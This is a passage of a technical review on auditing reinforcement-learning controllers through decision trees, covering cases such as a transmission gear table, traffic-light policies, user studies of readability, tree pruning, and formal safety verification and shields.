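An and colleagues tested the corrected trees in a simulated 463-square-metre building with January weather. Over the month, the trees used 149.6 kWh less than the building's default controller in one city and 71.8 kWh less in the other. This shows that the corrected trees work as controllers. However, the study does not compare the Tucson tree before and after the repair, so it is unknown how often the 88 leaves would have been used or how cold the rooms would have become.

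### A gear table with one odd entry

Car engineers already control much of the drivetrain with look-up tables, and an international safety standard for vehicle software makes it hard to use neural networks instead. In *Explainable reinforcement learning for powertrain control engineering*, Laflamme, Doppler and colleagues (2025) therefore trained networks to choose the gear of an automatic transmission, then converted the networks into tables. The group included engineers from Bosch, a large car-parts supplier.

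The policy has only three inputs: the car's speed, the engine's speed and the position of the accelerator pedal. The researchers could therefore sample the network on a regular grid of 100 values per input, or a million combinations in all. This avoided the gaps that recordings of normal driving would leave. They fitted trees of different depths to the samples. To turn a tree into a table, they collected every threshold the tree applies to each input and filled in the gear for each combination. A tree of depth 3 gave a table with 30 entries.

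The half of the table for a pedal pressed no more than halfway looks like this, after merging rows with the same gears.

| Engine speed | Up to 20.45 km/h | 20.45 to 39.54 km/h | Above 39.54 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 2,091 rpm | gear 2 | gear 6 | gear 8 |
| 2,091 to 3,667 rpm | gear 3 | gear 3 | gear 8 |
| Above 3,667 rpm | gear 3 | gear 3 | gear 5 |

The bottom-right entry contradicts ordinary driving experience. A lower gear makes the engine turn faster at a given road speed, so following this entry speeds up an engine that is already turning fast, even though the driver is pressing the pedal only lightly. The column has no upper limit, so the entry also applies at motorway speeds. Laflamme and colleagues point out that someone looking at the table can notice the oddity.

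A simulated drive confirmed that the entry matters in practice. About 240 seconds into a standard test cycle, the tree shifted down to gear 5, while the neural network and the conventional benchmark controller both stayed in gear 8. The fault therefore came from approximating the network with such a small tree. An auditor who read the table as a description of the network would have wrongly attributed the downshift to the network.

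Laflamme and colleagues suggest that engineers could change the entry to gear 8 and check that the policy improves, but do not report doing so. Another remedy is a deeper tree, which follows the network more closely. At a depth of around 9, the trees' fuel economy came reliably close to the network's, but the table was much longer. In the example with the odd entry, the network achieved 46.5 miles per gallon, the tree 40.9 and the benchmark 38.8.

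The other half of the table, for a pedal pressed more than halfway, contains a similar pattern that the paper doesn't discuss. Above 39.54 km/h, the table selects gear 6 up to an engine speed of 3,485 rpm and gear 4 beyond it. An engineer might accept these entries because pressing the pedal is a good reason for a lower gear, but that doesn't explain why the gear should drop as the engine speeds up. Because the standard is unwritten, it is hard to tell whether the researchers found these entries reasonable or didn't notice them. With an explicit rule like the one for room temperatures, they would have had to decide whether each entry was acceptable.

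### Trees that describe a policy's errors

Carmel and Katz (2023), in *On Reducing Undesirable Behavior in Deep Reinforcement Learning Models*, use a tree to evaluate a policy's actions rather than to choose them. The tree takes a situation and the action the policy chose in it, and classifies the pair as desirable or undesirable. An expert sets the standard by labelling examples, which is useful when they can recognise a bad decision but can't write down a general rule for it. The finished tree provides such a rule, which the expert can read to learn what the bad decisions have in common.

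One of Carmel and Katz's policies controls the traffic lights at a junction with eight lanes. The agent receives 80 yes-or-no values, which show whether there are cars in each of ten segments of every lane, and gives a green light to one of four groups of lanes. Carmel and Katz labelled a decision undesirable if the green light went to empty lanes while cars filled the two segments nearest the junction in another lane. They trained the tree on about 14,000 undesirable and 82,000 desirable decisions. The tree had a depth of 10 and an accuracy above 99%, with both classes weighted equally.

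They then read the top three levels. One path classifies an action as undesirable if the lane from east to west is empty, at least one segment of the lane from north to south has cars in it, and the action is anything other than a green light for north–south traffic. This rule is roughly right but too broad if taken literally, because it would also classify a green light for a crowded left-turn lane as undesirable. Tests further down the tree can make such exceptions, which a reader who stops after three levels will miss.

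Carmel and Katz then retrained the agent, reducing its reward whenever the tree classified a decision as undesirable. The share of undesirable decisions fell by about 89%, and the total reward rose. The same method reduced undesirable decisions by about 93% in the game Snake, where the agent sometimes turned away from an apple for no reason. In Aurora, a system that decides how fast a computer sends data over a network, it reduced them by about 60%.

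These results show that the trees are useful for correcting faults, but the researchers already knew about the faults. They had selected the examples by a fixed criterion, and the trees mostly reproduced it. For Aurora, for instance, the error was slowing down when the network was in good condition, which Carmel and Katz defined as a ratio of packets sent to packets received below 1.2 in each of the last ten time steps. The tree's rule for undesirable decisions has thresholds of 1.195 and 1.2. This shows that a tree can recover a rule from examples, but not that an expert can learn something new from the tree. Carmel and Katz read the trees themselves, and they leave a double-blind trial of labelling and interpretation to future work.

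Carmel and Katz also used VIPER to extract a tree of the traffic policy, which had 3,139 nodes, compared with 511 in the tree of errors. On one of its upper paths, a car is waiting to turn left from the east, but the lights turn green for cars turning left from the north and south. This could be a mistake, or there could be a longer queue in those lanes. The upper levels do not contain enough information to tell, and Carmel and Katz conclude that these paths alone cannot fully explain the policy's actions. The tree of errors does not have this problem because each leaf already classifies the action as an error or not, but it covers only errors that somebody has labelled.

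### Calibrating a radio telescope

In *Reinforcement Learning for Data-Driven Workflows in Radio Interferometry*, Kirk, Rau and Ramyaa (2024) had a better way to check a tree's decisions than their own judgement. A radio interferometer combines the signals of many antennas into one image. Before making the image, astronomers have to remove interference and calibrate the antennas to correct for distortions the equipment adds to the signal. They often average the data first, which reduces noise and saves computing time but can also erase the distortions they need to measure.

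The agent in this study chooses among six actions based on four statistics of a data set: the average signal, the maximum signal, the variation over time, and the variation over frequency. Four actions calibrate the data after different kinds of averaging, one removes interference, and one does nothing. Existing practice has clear standards for these choices. For example, if the signal varies over time but hardly over frequency, it makes sense to average over frequency. Strong interference must be removed before calibration because it would distort the corrections.

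Kirk and colleagues fitted a tree to the best actions for their simulated data and found that its rules agreed with what an expert in the field would do. They are radio astronomers and computer scientists, and the paper doesn't mention an outside panel of experts. But they had also tried every possible sequence of two actions on each of about 4,000 data sets (36 per data set), so they knew which choice was best by their own measure of image quality and computing time. Those trials are stronger evidence than a reader's impression that the rules look sensible. They could test every sequence only because they had deliberately kept the problem small, and they invented the computing times in their measure to make the differences between actions larger.

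In one case in the study, a map of the best actions pointed to a weakness in a tool the agent had to use. Kirk and colleagues tried two programs for removing interference. The situations that called for each action formed clear, separate regions with one program but much less orderly regions with the other, because the second program left some interference behind and no later action could fully repair the damage. The researchers already knew that the second program's default settings coped badly with this type of interference.

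### Relying on the wrong cue

A policy can also choose the right action for the wrong reason. In the game Pong, the opponent's paddle follows the ball, so a policy that relies on the paddle's position instead of the ball's can play well for a long time. It will fail as soon as it faces an opponent that moves differently. The leaves of its tree might hold sensible actions for every situation in training, but an expert would notice the problem in the tests, which would use the paddle's position where a human player would use the ball's.

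*Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2025) lists detecting misalignment as one use of interpretable policies. Misalignment is a difference between what a policy has learned to do and what its designers intended. The paper cites two others for this use, one by Delfosse and colleagues (2024) and one by Marton and colleagues, who developed SYMPOL.

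How the tree was made matters for this purpose. A SYMPOL tree is itself the policy, so if the tree tests the wrong input, the policy does too. A tree fitted to a network may test one input where the network uses another that usually changes with it. For example, the tree distilled from a grid controller in 2026 relied mainly on different inputs than the network did. To check a suspicious cue in a fitted tree, an engineer would have to change that input alone and see whether the network's decision changes. Exact trees avoid this problem, but they can still be hard to interpret when the inputs rise and fall together, as the voltage controller's weights show.

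### Faults found and expectations confirmed

In two of the cases described here in detail, a tree revealed a fault that the researchers had not already identified: the 88 leaves of the heating controller in Tucson and the odd entry in the gear table. The trees of the voltage controller, the attacking agent, the operating agent and the telescope confirmed what their readers expected. The trees by Carmel and Katz also count as confirmations, because they described faults that people had already labelled. Confirmations therefore outnumber newly found faults by five to two, and would still outnumber them if both papers that Kohler and colleagues cite for misalignment counted as faults found.

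The count is weak evidence of how often policies have faults, because researchers choose which policies to study and which findings to publish. When experts report that a policy matches what they expected, the finding is also hard to interpret without knowing which faults they would have noticed. For example, readers of the voltage controller recognized a familiar strategy in its weights, but those weights don't show whether the controller pushes the voltage in the right direction.

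Both faults were in the fitted trees. The network behind the gear table behaved correctly where its tree did not, and nobody traced the errors in Tucson back to the original controller. Neither case shows a tree exposing an unknown fault in the original policy, which is the purpose of the audit. They are better evidence for checking a tree before using it as the controller.

Both faults involved outputs that look normal by themselves. Gear 5 is an ordinary gear, and a low heating setpoint is appropriate for an empty room. An auditor who looked only for the inputs that lead to extreme outputs would have missed both faults. An and colleagues found the heating fault by starting from a condition, rooms that are too cold, and Laflamme and colleagues found the gear fault in a table short enough to read in full.

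## Whether a person can read the regions

The audit's third premise is that an expert can read the region behind a given output. Whether they can depends on the size of the tree and the expert's task. A person can read all 30 entries of the gear table, but a program had to check the heating tree's 1,646 leaves.

The easiest task is to follow a path from one observation to its leaf, which takes ten tests in a balanced tree with 1,024 leaves. Predicting what the policy will do in a described situation is harder if the reader has only a summary. Surveying an output takes far more work, because the reader has to find every leaf that produces it and understand each leaf's conditions. If 300 of the 1,024 leaves produce the action, the reader has to understand 300 sets of ten conditions. An audit requires this full survey, since any of the 300 leaves could be the harmful one.

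### Weighted sums and scattered leaves

Long paths are not a serious problem when each test uses one variable. If a path requires the voltage at bus 5 to be above 0.95 p.u., below 1.08 and above 0.98, the three conditions combine into one interval, from 0.98 to 1.08. A leaf that depends on ten voltages can therefore be described by at most ten intervals, however deep the tree is.

The tests in an exact tree made from a neural network are weighted sums, which don't combine in this way. In the voltage controller's formula for reactive power, bus 5 has a weight of 0.019 and bus 10 a weight of −0.013. A rise of 0.01 p.u. at bus 5 therefore has the same effect as a fall of about 0.015 p.u. at bus 10, and changes at the other eight buses can cancel either one. An engineer who knows that the sum is above its limit still can't tell whether any particular voltage is high or low. Ten of these tests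 contain 110 numbers. An inner box is easier to read but leaves out part of the region.

One output can also come from many leaves scattered across the tree. Ringer and Tokic fitted trees to a Mountain Car policy and found that the trees stopped growing at 340 leaves, even with a limit of 2,048. The policy chooses among three actions, so at least one action must have 114 or more leaves. Mountain Car is a toy problem with two inputs, and the tree has only axis-parallel splits. An exact tree for a larger policy can have far more regions.

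### Studies with participants

Kohler and colleagues cite work from 2010 to 2014 as evidence that people find decision trees easier to understand than linear formulas, oblique trees or neural networks. Some of that work concerned classifiers for protein function, not controllers. The finding also suggests that exact trees are harder to understand than ordinary decision trees, because exact trees are oblique and often have a linear formula in each leaf.

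PolicyExplainer, the tool from *Why?*, answers "when?" questions about an action with a tree fitted to the policy's full list of states. The tree matches the policy in at least 99% of those states. The tool shows the rules for the three leaves with that action that the most states reach.

Ten computer science graduate students with little or no experience of reinforcement learning tried PolicyExplainer on Taxi, a game in which the agent carries a passenger across a small grid. They also used a text interface based on Hayes and Shah's method, which lists every condition under which the agent takes a given action. With either interface, students took about 56 seconds on average to understand an answer about when the agent takes an action, but the average for text leaves out answers they abandoned as too long and difficult. Those who finished interpreted the answers correctly, and all ten preferred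 PolicyExplainer's pictures.

The researchers attribute this preference to the visual format. But the pictures showed at most three leaves, while the text gave the complete answer that an audit needs, so the study can't separate the effect of the format from the effect of showing less. A fairer test would show all the leaves as pictures.

The times give a rough idea of how long a full survey would take. If the students read between one and three rules in 56 seconds, each rule took them 19 to 56 seconds. At that rate, the heating tree's 1,646 leaves would take nine to 26 hours, which is feasible for a safety audit. A Mountain Car network with two layers of 32 units can have up to 280,000 regions, which would take 1,500 to 4,400 hours. Both estimates are probably too low, because Taxi has only four input variables and the students didn't have to judge whether the actions were right.

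In a separate ten-minute session, the researchers asked the students to imagine they were supervisors and report anything unexpected. One agent was a robot that could carry two boxes but had learned to carry only one at a time, which is inefficient but not harmful. All ten students examined it and found it the most interesting agent, but *Why?* does not report how many noticed the habit without help.

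In a demonstration, an invented user asks when the robot picks up a box, looks at the rules from three leaves, and concludes that the robot does so only when it is carrying nothing. That conclusion is justified only if the action has no other leaves, because a fourth could contain an exception.

In a second study of PolicyExplainer, three HIV and vaccine researchers, each with at least four years of experience, explored a policy that chooses drugs from six measurements of a patient's condition. A visualisation expert operated the tool for them. The researchers interpreted the explanations correctly, and one pointed out a state that stood apart from the clusters of similar patients. *Why?* does not report that they found a wrong prescription or that one had been planted for them to find.

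Better evidence that people can find faults nobody has told them about comes from another kind of tree. *Beyond Value* (Lam, Tabatabai and colleagues, 2022) studied an agent that plays a strategy game by looking two moves ahead. Its search tree contains predictions of future positions, not tests on the inputs. Seven graduate students who had taken a reinforcement learning course but did not know the game received a 30-minute tutorial. They spent the rest of the two-hour session writing rules that the predictions should obey, for example that a damaged base never recovers. A program then looked for violations.

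The students wrote 126 rules. The researchers judged that 98 followed from the rules of the game, 12 were reasonable suspicions and 16 were wrong. About 70% of the valid rules were original, and the students had adapted the rest from a handout or from screenshots of known flaws. The agent's predictions violated one student's rule that a player whose base in one part of the map has been destroyed has no chance of winning there.

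The program could check far more predictions than a person could read. The agent's developers used the same method on one game with 103,520 predicted changes of position and found 26,540 in which the enemy's base gained health. But the method depends on the rules people think of, and these varied widely. One student wrote 41 valid rules, mostly checks on the limits of a few variables, while another wrote only 13 but covered ten of the 15 types of flaw that the researchers distinguished. We can't tell what share of the agent's flaws the students found without a complete list of them.

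Shefin, Rahman and colleagues (2025), in *xSRL*, ran a much larger study of whether people can predict a policy's behaviour, with 270 university students and online workers. The agent had to reach a goal without hitting obstacles while an attacker sometimes changed its actions. Some participants saw a graph in which each point is a group of similar states and each arrow an action. Others saw estimates of future reward and risk for single states, or a graph that included these estimates. Participants predicted the agent's action in a risky state, chose a reason for it, predicted whether the agent would succeed, and picked the safer of two agents.

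| Explanation | Correct answers, unprotected agent | Correct answers, protected agent | Picked the safer agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimates for single states | 48% | 69% | 70% |
| Graph | 60% | 74% | 84% |
| Graph with estimates | 60% | 77% | 81% |

The last column is the average over three ways of protecting the agent. The 74% for the graph is doubtful, because the results for the three protected agents average only 64.5%. A view of the whole policy helped people more than details about single states, though many of their answers were still wrong.

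The graphs were also poor descriptions of the agents. They predicted the agent's action correctly 63% of the time when there was no attack, but only 32% to 34% of the time for the protected agents. Someone can therefore understand a graph perfectly and still be wrong about the policy. The researchers had also explained the attacks and shown videos of them beforehand, so the participants didn't have to discover the danger themselves.

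None of these studies asked domain experts to search all the regions behind an output for a fault that nobody had announced.

| Study | Participants | Experts in the task? | Had to find an unannounced fault? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Why?*, first study | 10 computer science students | no | partly: an odd but harmless habit |
| *Why?*, second study | 3 HIV and vaccine researchers | yes | no |
| Lam and colleagues | 7 students with AI training | no | yes, in the agent's predictions |
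| Shefin and colleagues | 270 students and online workers | no | no |

### Measuring readability without people

User studies are expensive, so Kohler and colleagues looked for measurements that could replace them. They used the time a computer takes to choose one action as a proxy for the effort of following the policy's reasoning in one situation, and the policy's size in bytes as a proxy for the effort of reading the whole policy. To make the comparison fair, they rewrote each policy as a plain Python program that performs its calculations one at a time.

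One study trained about 40,000 policies and measured those for the simpler control tasks. For a similar number of parameters, trees chose actions faster than neural networks, but the networks could take up fewer bytes. A tree follows only one path to choose each action, so its speed depends on that path alone, while its size includes every branch. Size is closer to what matters in an audit, and by that measure a tree can be worse than the network it explains.

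Neither proxy depends on what the policy's variables and actions mean. If someone swapped the actions in two leaves of the voltage controller, its size and speed would stay the same even if the new actions damaged the grid. Replacing "voltage at bus 5" with "x5" would make the program smaller but harder to understand. Ringer and Tokic, who measure readability by the number of leaves, acknowledge that people may find a larger tree easier to read if its variables have clear meanings. The number of leaves behind each output and the number of conditions on each leaf would together be a better proxy for the work of an audit, but they would not show whether the reader notices a mistake.

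### Pruning a tree and recording the edits

A smaller tree is easier to read. If both answers to a test lead to the same action, an auditor can shrink the tree by deleting the test, without changing the policy. Ringer and Tokic do this after every pruning step, but the pruning itself removes branches that affect the policy's actions.

The main algorithm runs the tree, counts how often each node is used, and tries removing a batch of the least used nodes. It then runs the smaller tree and keeps the change if the average reward stays above a minimum. Otherwise, it splits the batch in half and tries removing each half separately.

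The minimum depends on the reward after the previous step. Suppose the original tree earns 100 points, the user allows a drop of 5 points per step, and the reward may never fall below 80. The first change must leave at least 95 points. If it leaves 96, the next change must leave at least 91, so a series of small losses can bring the reward down to 80.

On a lunar landing task, the algorithm reduced a tree from 1,024 leaves to 32, and the average reward fell from 237 to 206, still above the usual threshold of 200 for solving the task. The decline was uneven, since a tree with 126 leaves averaged only 164. Rewards also varied widely, with a reported spread of around 90 points or more for every tree.

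Pruning a tree by average reward can remove branches that are rarely used but important. Suppose a branch is used in one landing out of 200 and prevents a crash that would lower the reward by 200 points. Removing it lowers the average by only one point, which would barely affect the algorithm's decision to prune. If the branch is harmful instead, removing it makes the tree safer but hides the fault from anyone using the tree to audit the original policy.

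The record of edits makes up for part of this loss. Ringer and Tokic save each accepted change with its effect on the reward, so an auditor can look up the removed branches. For an audit of the original policy, this record may be more useful than the final tree, because it contains branches the policy seldom uses. But pruning 1,024 leaves to 32 removes 992, and checking all of them takes about as much work as reading the original tree. The record matters less if the owner deploys the pruned tree, because the auditor then has only 32 leaves to read.

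*Mental Model Alignment* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) prunes behaviour trees towards a target of about four levels, based on research into working memory. In these trees, an agent tries a main plan and switches to a backup if the plan fails. The algorithm trims branches that lead to low rewards and gives backup plans a higher priority for deletion than main plans, although the paper also describes backup plans as worth keeping. This may produce a good summary of normal behaviour, but an auditor particularly needs to see what the policy does when things go badly.

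### Merging repeated parts

Merging identical parts of a tree makes it smaller without removing rare behaviour. For example, a controller's setpoint might depend only on how many of ten voltages are above 1.05 p.u., with a different setpoint for each count from 0 to 10. A tree for this rule needs 1,023 tests and has 1,024 leaves, of which 252 belong to a count of five. Branches that have the same count after testing the same voltages continue identically, and merging them reduces the tree to 55 tests and 11 end points.

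*Explaining Control Policies through Predicate Decision Diagrams* (Chakraborty, Dubslaff and colleagues, 2025) builds diagrams of this kind from trees that reproduce a controller's table of states. The method puts the tree's tests into a fixed order, searching for one that makes the diagram smaller, and merges identical parts. Like NN2EQCDT, it deletes branches that no input can follow.

In half of the cases studied, the diagram had no more tests than the tree. Compared with older diagrams that split each number into separate bits, the new diagrams are 77% smaller on average and the trees are 73% smaller, which makes the new diagrams about 15% smaller than the trees. The saving is modest because a tree can apply its tests in a different order on each branch, while a diagram must keep the same order throughout to allow merging.

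A diagram also doesn't reduce the number of routes to an output. In the counting example, 252 routes lead to the end point for a count of five. An engineer who recognises the counting pattern can describe them in a sentence, but without it has 252 sets of conditions to understand.

The method is less promising for exact trees made from neural networks. Chakraborty and colleagues found in early experiments that tests on weighted sums led to less merging and larger diagrams. In a converted network, the weights usually differ from branch to branch, so identical parts are probably rare.

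The last step of their method shrinks the diagram by changing its outputs for states that are not in the table. This is harmless if the table contains every state the controller can encounter. Otherwise, an auditor should skip this step, because the diagram may show actions that the original tree would not take.

### Choosing which regions to read first

An auditor who can't read every region can start with the ones the policy visits most. In the grid tree from 2026, one leaf covers 89.6% of the samples, and the other 99 average about 0.1% each. If the auditor stops after reading enough leaves to cover 99% of decisions, a controller that acts every five minutes would still make about 1,050 decisions a year in the unread regions.

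Sorting by volume gives a very different order. If each of ten voltages normally stays within a quarter of its admitted range, normal operation takes up (1/4)^10 of the input box, or about a millionth. The list may therefore start with large regions that the grid never enters, and those it enters every day may come much later.

A small, rarely visited region comes near the end of the list whether regions are sorted by size or by visits, even though the policy has had little training there. Listing the least-visited regions first is not a good solution, because a large tree can have many leaves with no visits, and some of these may describe combinations of voltages that no real grid could produce.

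It makes more sense to sort regions by how far the policy departs from an outside standard, such as a droop curve. A program can calculate the largest difference in each region, so a small region with a very wrong setpoint moves to the top of the list. Shefin and colleagues similarly show participants the states with the highest estimated risk. But they estimate risk from a cost function that the designers define, so the estimate can omit the same harms as the reward.

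An auditor can guard against gaps in the standard by also reading some leaves at random, giving each leaf the same chance of being picked regardless of its size. In the Tucson heating tree, 100 leaves picked this way would include at least one of the 88 wrong ones more than 99% of the time. If only one leaf were wrong, the sample would include it 6% of the time.

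## Harm that no single region shows

An expert who has read every leaf of a tree knows what the policy does in each situation, but not what happens afterwards. The audit's fourth premise is that the expert can recognise harm from a region and its output alone. A thermostat with two leaves shows how this can fail.

The thermostat heats the room below 21 degrees and cools it at 21 or above. An engineer who wants the room at 21 degrees would accept both rules. But suppose each action changes the temperature by 2 degrees. From 20 degrees, the thermostat heats the room to 22, cools it back to 20, and repeats this forever. The room never reaches 21, and the constant switching wears out the equipment. Every other starting temperature leads to a similar loop. From 15 degrees, for example, the room warms to 21 and then alternates between 19 and 21.

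The leaves don't show how much each action changes the temperature, and the problem depends on that amount. If each action changed the temperature by 0.1 degrees, the same tree would hold the room within 0.1 degrees of the target. Looking one step ahead doesn't reveal the problem either. An and colleagues tested whether their heating and cooling controller would keep a comfortable room comfortable one step later. The thermostat would pass that test, since 20 and 22 degrees are both within the winter comfort range they used.

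### Trees in place of smooth controllers

A tree with a fixed action in each leaf is prone to this kind of loop. At 20 degrees, a controller with a continuous output could heat half as much and stop at 21, but the thermostat's tree has no such action.

In July 2026, *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* reported the effect in a simulation of a pole balanced on a moving cart. The original network could apply any force between −3 and 3. The researchers added random noise to its actions while recording it, so that the data included recoveries from near-failures. They then fitted a tree with a maximum depth of 7. They gave the tree an extra input, the pole's angle plus a multiple of its angular velocity, so that a single test could draw a slanted boundary in the plane of those two variables.

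The tree kept the pole up for all 1,000 steps in each of 50 runs, earning the same reward as the network. But the network held the pole almost still, while the tree rocked it between two angles by rapidly reversing the force. The researchers captured this difference by measuring the largest angle after the pole had settled and how often the force changed direction. They warn that such switching could severely wear real hardware. They suggest smoothing the tree's output but have not tried it.

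The study is better evidence that the effect exists than of its size. It gives the swing as about ±0.5 radians but counts a run as a failure beyond ±0.209 radians, so if no run failed, at least one of these figures must be wrong. The text gives no figure for the rate of switching. It also treats the successful runs as a mathematical proof of stability, which 50 runs can't provide. The work was a master's seminar project on a single toy problem.

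An exact tree with a formula in each leaf has the same smooth output as the network, so the conversion adds no switching. But if the network oscillates, the tree does too, and its leaves may still look as sensible as the thermostat's.

### Recording what happens next

Bewley and Lawry (2021), in *TRIPLETREE*, build information about consequences into the tree. An ordinary fitted tree groups observations by the policy's action. TripleTree also groups them by value, meaning the total discounted reward that follows, and by how the state changes in the next time step. For every possible split, the algorithm calculates

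quality = w_A · ΔA/A₀ + w_V · ΔV/V₀ + w_D · ΔD/D₀,

where ΔA, ΔV and ΔD are the amounts by which the split reduces the variation in action, value and state change. A₀, V₀ and D₀ are the variations in the whole data set, and dividing by them puts the three on the same scale. The user chooses the weights. Setting w_V and w_D to zero gives a tree that describes only the policy's actions.

The algorithm then goes through the recordings in order and counts how often the agent moves from each leaf to each other leaf, and how long it stays before moving. For the thermostat, these counts would show that the agent always alternates between one step of heating and one step of cooling once the room has settled into its loop. Logemann and Veith's neighbourhood graph shows only which regions touch, not how often the agent crosses from one to another.

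A loop still needs interpreting, because it may be the best behavior under the reward. In one of Bewley and Lawry's tests, a car on a straight road loses 100 points if it hits the wall at either end and earns a little for speed, so the best policy is to drive back and forth around the middle of the road.

Bewley and Lawry also applied TripleTree to the best-scoring Lunar Lander policy in a public collection, using 100,000 recorded observations and a tree of 450 leaves. By linking leaves into likely paths, they found two weaknesses that no single leaf shows. The craft took a wider route when it approached from the right, and sometimes missed the landing zone and then had to shuffle sideways along the ground. It also returned directly to upright from a tilt to one side but overshot from the other, which they describe as typical of a poorly tuned controller.

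This is a better result for the audit than the faults in the heating and gear trees, because the weaknesses appear to be in the original policy. But the paths are reconstructions, and some may never occur. If some runs go from leaf A to leaf B and others from B to C, the method can join them into a path from A to C that no run follows, so an auditor should replay any suspicious path with the policy. The method needs no model of the environment and no definition of harm, but it can only show consequences that appear in the recordings.

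### Following every starting state forward

Reachability analysis covers all the starting states in a given set, including those that no recording contains. For the thermostat, the set could be every temperature from 19 up to but not including 21. The heating leaf applies to all of them and raises them to between 21 and 23. The cooling leaf then returns them to the starting range. No new temperatures appear, which proves that the room always stays between 19 and 23 degrees. If the starting set were 20 to 22, the analysis would split it at 21 and follow the two parts separately.

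The proof is correct, but the thermostat still switches at every step. To detect this, someone has to count the switches in, say, the last hour, add that count to the state, and define a limit. A reachability analysis can then check that limit the same way it checks a temperature limit.

*Safety Verification of Decision-Tree Policies in Continuous Time* (Schilling, Lukina and colleagues, 2023) analyses trees that control physical systems described by differential equations. The method splits the set of states at the tree's thresholds, applies each leaf's action to the states that fall in that leaf, and computes a set that contains every state the system can pass through before the next decision. An analysis that checks only the moments of decision would miss a drone that leaves its safe corridor and returns between two decisions.

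One of the trees, which Schilling and colleagues print in their conference slides, balances a pole on a cart with just three leaves.

| Pole angle (radians) | Angular velocity (radians per second) | Push on the cart |
|---|---|---|
| at or below −0.014 | any | left |
| above −0.014 | at or below −0.201 | left |
| above −0.014 | above −0.201 | right |

The tree makes a decision every 0.02 seconds and has no leaf for doing nothing, so the push often changes direction. The analysis proves that the pole's angle never exceeds 0.06, however long the system runs. The paper gives this limit in degrees at one point, but the equations and thresholds indicate radians, which would make it about 3.4 degrees. Motor wear from the frequent changes of direction would need a separate check.

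The largest tree verified in the paper has 177 nodes and controls a simulated quadrotor. Verifying it on a laptop took 84 seconds according to the paper's table and 6.5 minutes according to its text. Verifying trees of five to nine nodes for other tasks took between 7 seconds and about two minutes.

The amount of computation can grow steeply, because every decision can cut each set into as many parts as the tree has leaves. With three leaves and 25 decisions, there can be up to 3^25 sets, or about 850 billion. In practice, most sets fall entirely within one leaf, so the number stays far lower. But Schilling and colleagues prove that no algorithm can settle the question for every tree-controlled system, even with unlimited time and very simple systems. They could not verify a tree for the harder task in which the pole starts out hanging down.

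The computed sets are usually somewhat larger than the true ones, like the rectangles in Chang and colleagues' step-by-step verification. A "safe" verdict is therefore a proof, but an "unsafe" one may be a false alarm.

### Good trees that eventually fail

*VESPA* (König, Marton and colleagues, 2026) applied this kind of analysis to six tree policies for CartPole, all of which earned nearly the highest possible reward. CartPole's reward fully covers the safety rule, since the agent earns a point for every step until the pole falls or the cart leaves its track. Even so, the analysis could not prove any of the six policies safe for 200 steps, and it could prove one safe for only 27.

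For two of the trees, the researchers found actual runs that failed. One tree has a depth of 3, so it has at most eight leaves. An auditor could read all of it in minutes, but to find the failure would have to work out the combined effect of a long sequence of pushes. The other has a depth of 10 and failed from only 12 of 100 million sampled starts, so a test of 1,000 runs has about a 1 in 8,300 chance of including such a start. All six trees passed a check of the first ten steps, which is as far as Bastani and colleagues verified their own CartPole tree in 2018, using several approximations.

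König and colleagues then used the failures for further training. Their program traces each possible failure back some steps to a point where a different action might still prevent it, and starts half of the new training episodes there. On CartPole, the average number of steps with a proof rose from 63.8 to at least 92.7. No policy reached 200 steps, mainly because the verifier ran out of memory, and the average reward fell from 496 to 423 out of 500. On a version of Mountain Car with continuous actions, 53 of 60 training runs ended with a proof that the car reaches the top from every permitted start within 200 steps. Without the traced starts, further training achieved this in 46 runs.

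### Tracing a failure to one decision

Some harm that unfolds over many steps does come from a single decision. In *Safety Debugging of Tree-Ensemble Action Policies in AI Planning*, Cascioli, Jain and colleagues call a state safe if some policy could avoid failure from there with certainty. A fault is a decision in a safe state that can lead to an unsafe one. For example, if a car is going too fast to avoid a crash even by braking as hard as it can, the fault is the earlier decision to drive that fast.

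If all the starting states are safe, a policy is safe exactly when it has no faults. So the fourth premise is partly right, because every failure from a safe start involves at least one bad pair of condition and action, which an expert could find in a leaf. But the expert would have to know which states are still safe, and a tree of the policy's actions doesn't show this.

Cascioli and colleagues repeatedly find and repair faults in a policy. One program searches for runs that end in failure and identifies the faulty decisions in them. A second program changes the policy so that it takes a different action in each state where it made a faulty decision, and the search starts again. When the search finds no new faults, a verifier looks for any remaining failures. The default verifier, from *Safety Verification of Tree-Ensemble Policies via Predicate Abstraction*, saves work by treating groups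 of similar states as one.

The policies in these experiments are ensembles of 20 small trees that imitate neural networks. Each tree gives every action a score, and the policy takes the action with the highest total. The repair changes the scores in the leaves as little as possible and adds new trees only if that isn't enough. The table shows some of the results.

| Task | Starts from which the policy is unsafe, before → after | Runs that reach the goal, before → after |
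|---|---|---|
| Logistics problem based on one at Airbus | 100% → 0% | 69.4% → 100% |
| Truck on a one-way line | 100% → 1.2% | 0% → 98.8% |
| Inverted pendulum | 2.9% → 0% | 97.1% → 100% |
| Transport | 2.3% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| Stacking eight blocks | 1.3% → 0% | 91.8% → 37.3% |

Most of these percentages come from samples of 10,000 starts, so 0% is not a proof of safety. A verifier did prove the final policy safe in six of the 21 cases the paper lists.

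After the program replaced 15 faulty decisions, the block-stacking policy no longer did anything unsafe, but it reached its goal less than half as often. The repairs made it keep returning to where it had been, like the thermostat. Success also fell, from 17.2% to 13.8%, for a truck on an icy two-way line, although Cascioli and colleagues call block stacking the only exception to their finding that repairs don't reduce success. The Transport policy never reached its goal before or after the repair, so a safety check is little evidence of whether a policy works.

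### Explaining a shield instead of the policy

A shield leaves the policy unchanged and blocks its risky actions while the system runs. Shields are usually long tables of permitted actions, which are almost as hard to understand as a network. In June 2026, *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* presented a way to explain shields with several small trees.

The method needs a formal safety rule and a model that gives the probability of every outcome of every action. It uses them to calculate the risk of each action, which is the probability of breaking the rule if the agent takes that action now and the safest actions afterwards. The user sets a limit on this risk, and this limit divides the states into four categories.

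| Category | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Safe | every action is within the limit |
| Critical | some actions are within the limit and others are not |
| Dangerous | every action exceeds the limit, but nothing has gone wrong yet |
| Unsafe | the agent has already broken the rule |

One tree sorts states into these categories. For each of its critical or dangerous leaves, a second tree shows which actions the shield permits. If a user asks why the shield blocks an action, the method draws a third tree showing the most likely ways the action would lead to harm, which an ordinary leaf doesn't show. In the paper's example, a vehicle is at position 3 and an obstacle is at position 7. If the vehicle keeps its speed, it will be at position 5 after one step, and even braking won't prevent a collision within the next two steps.

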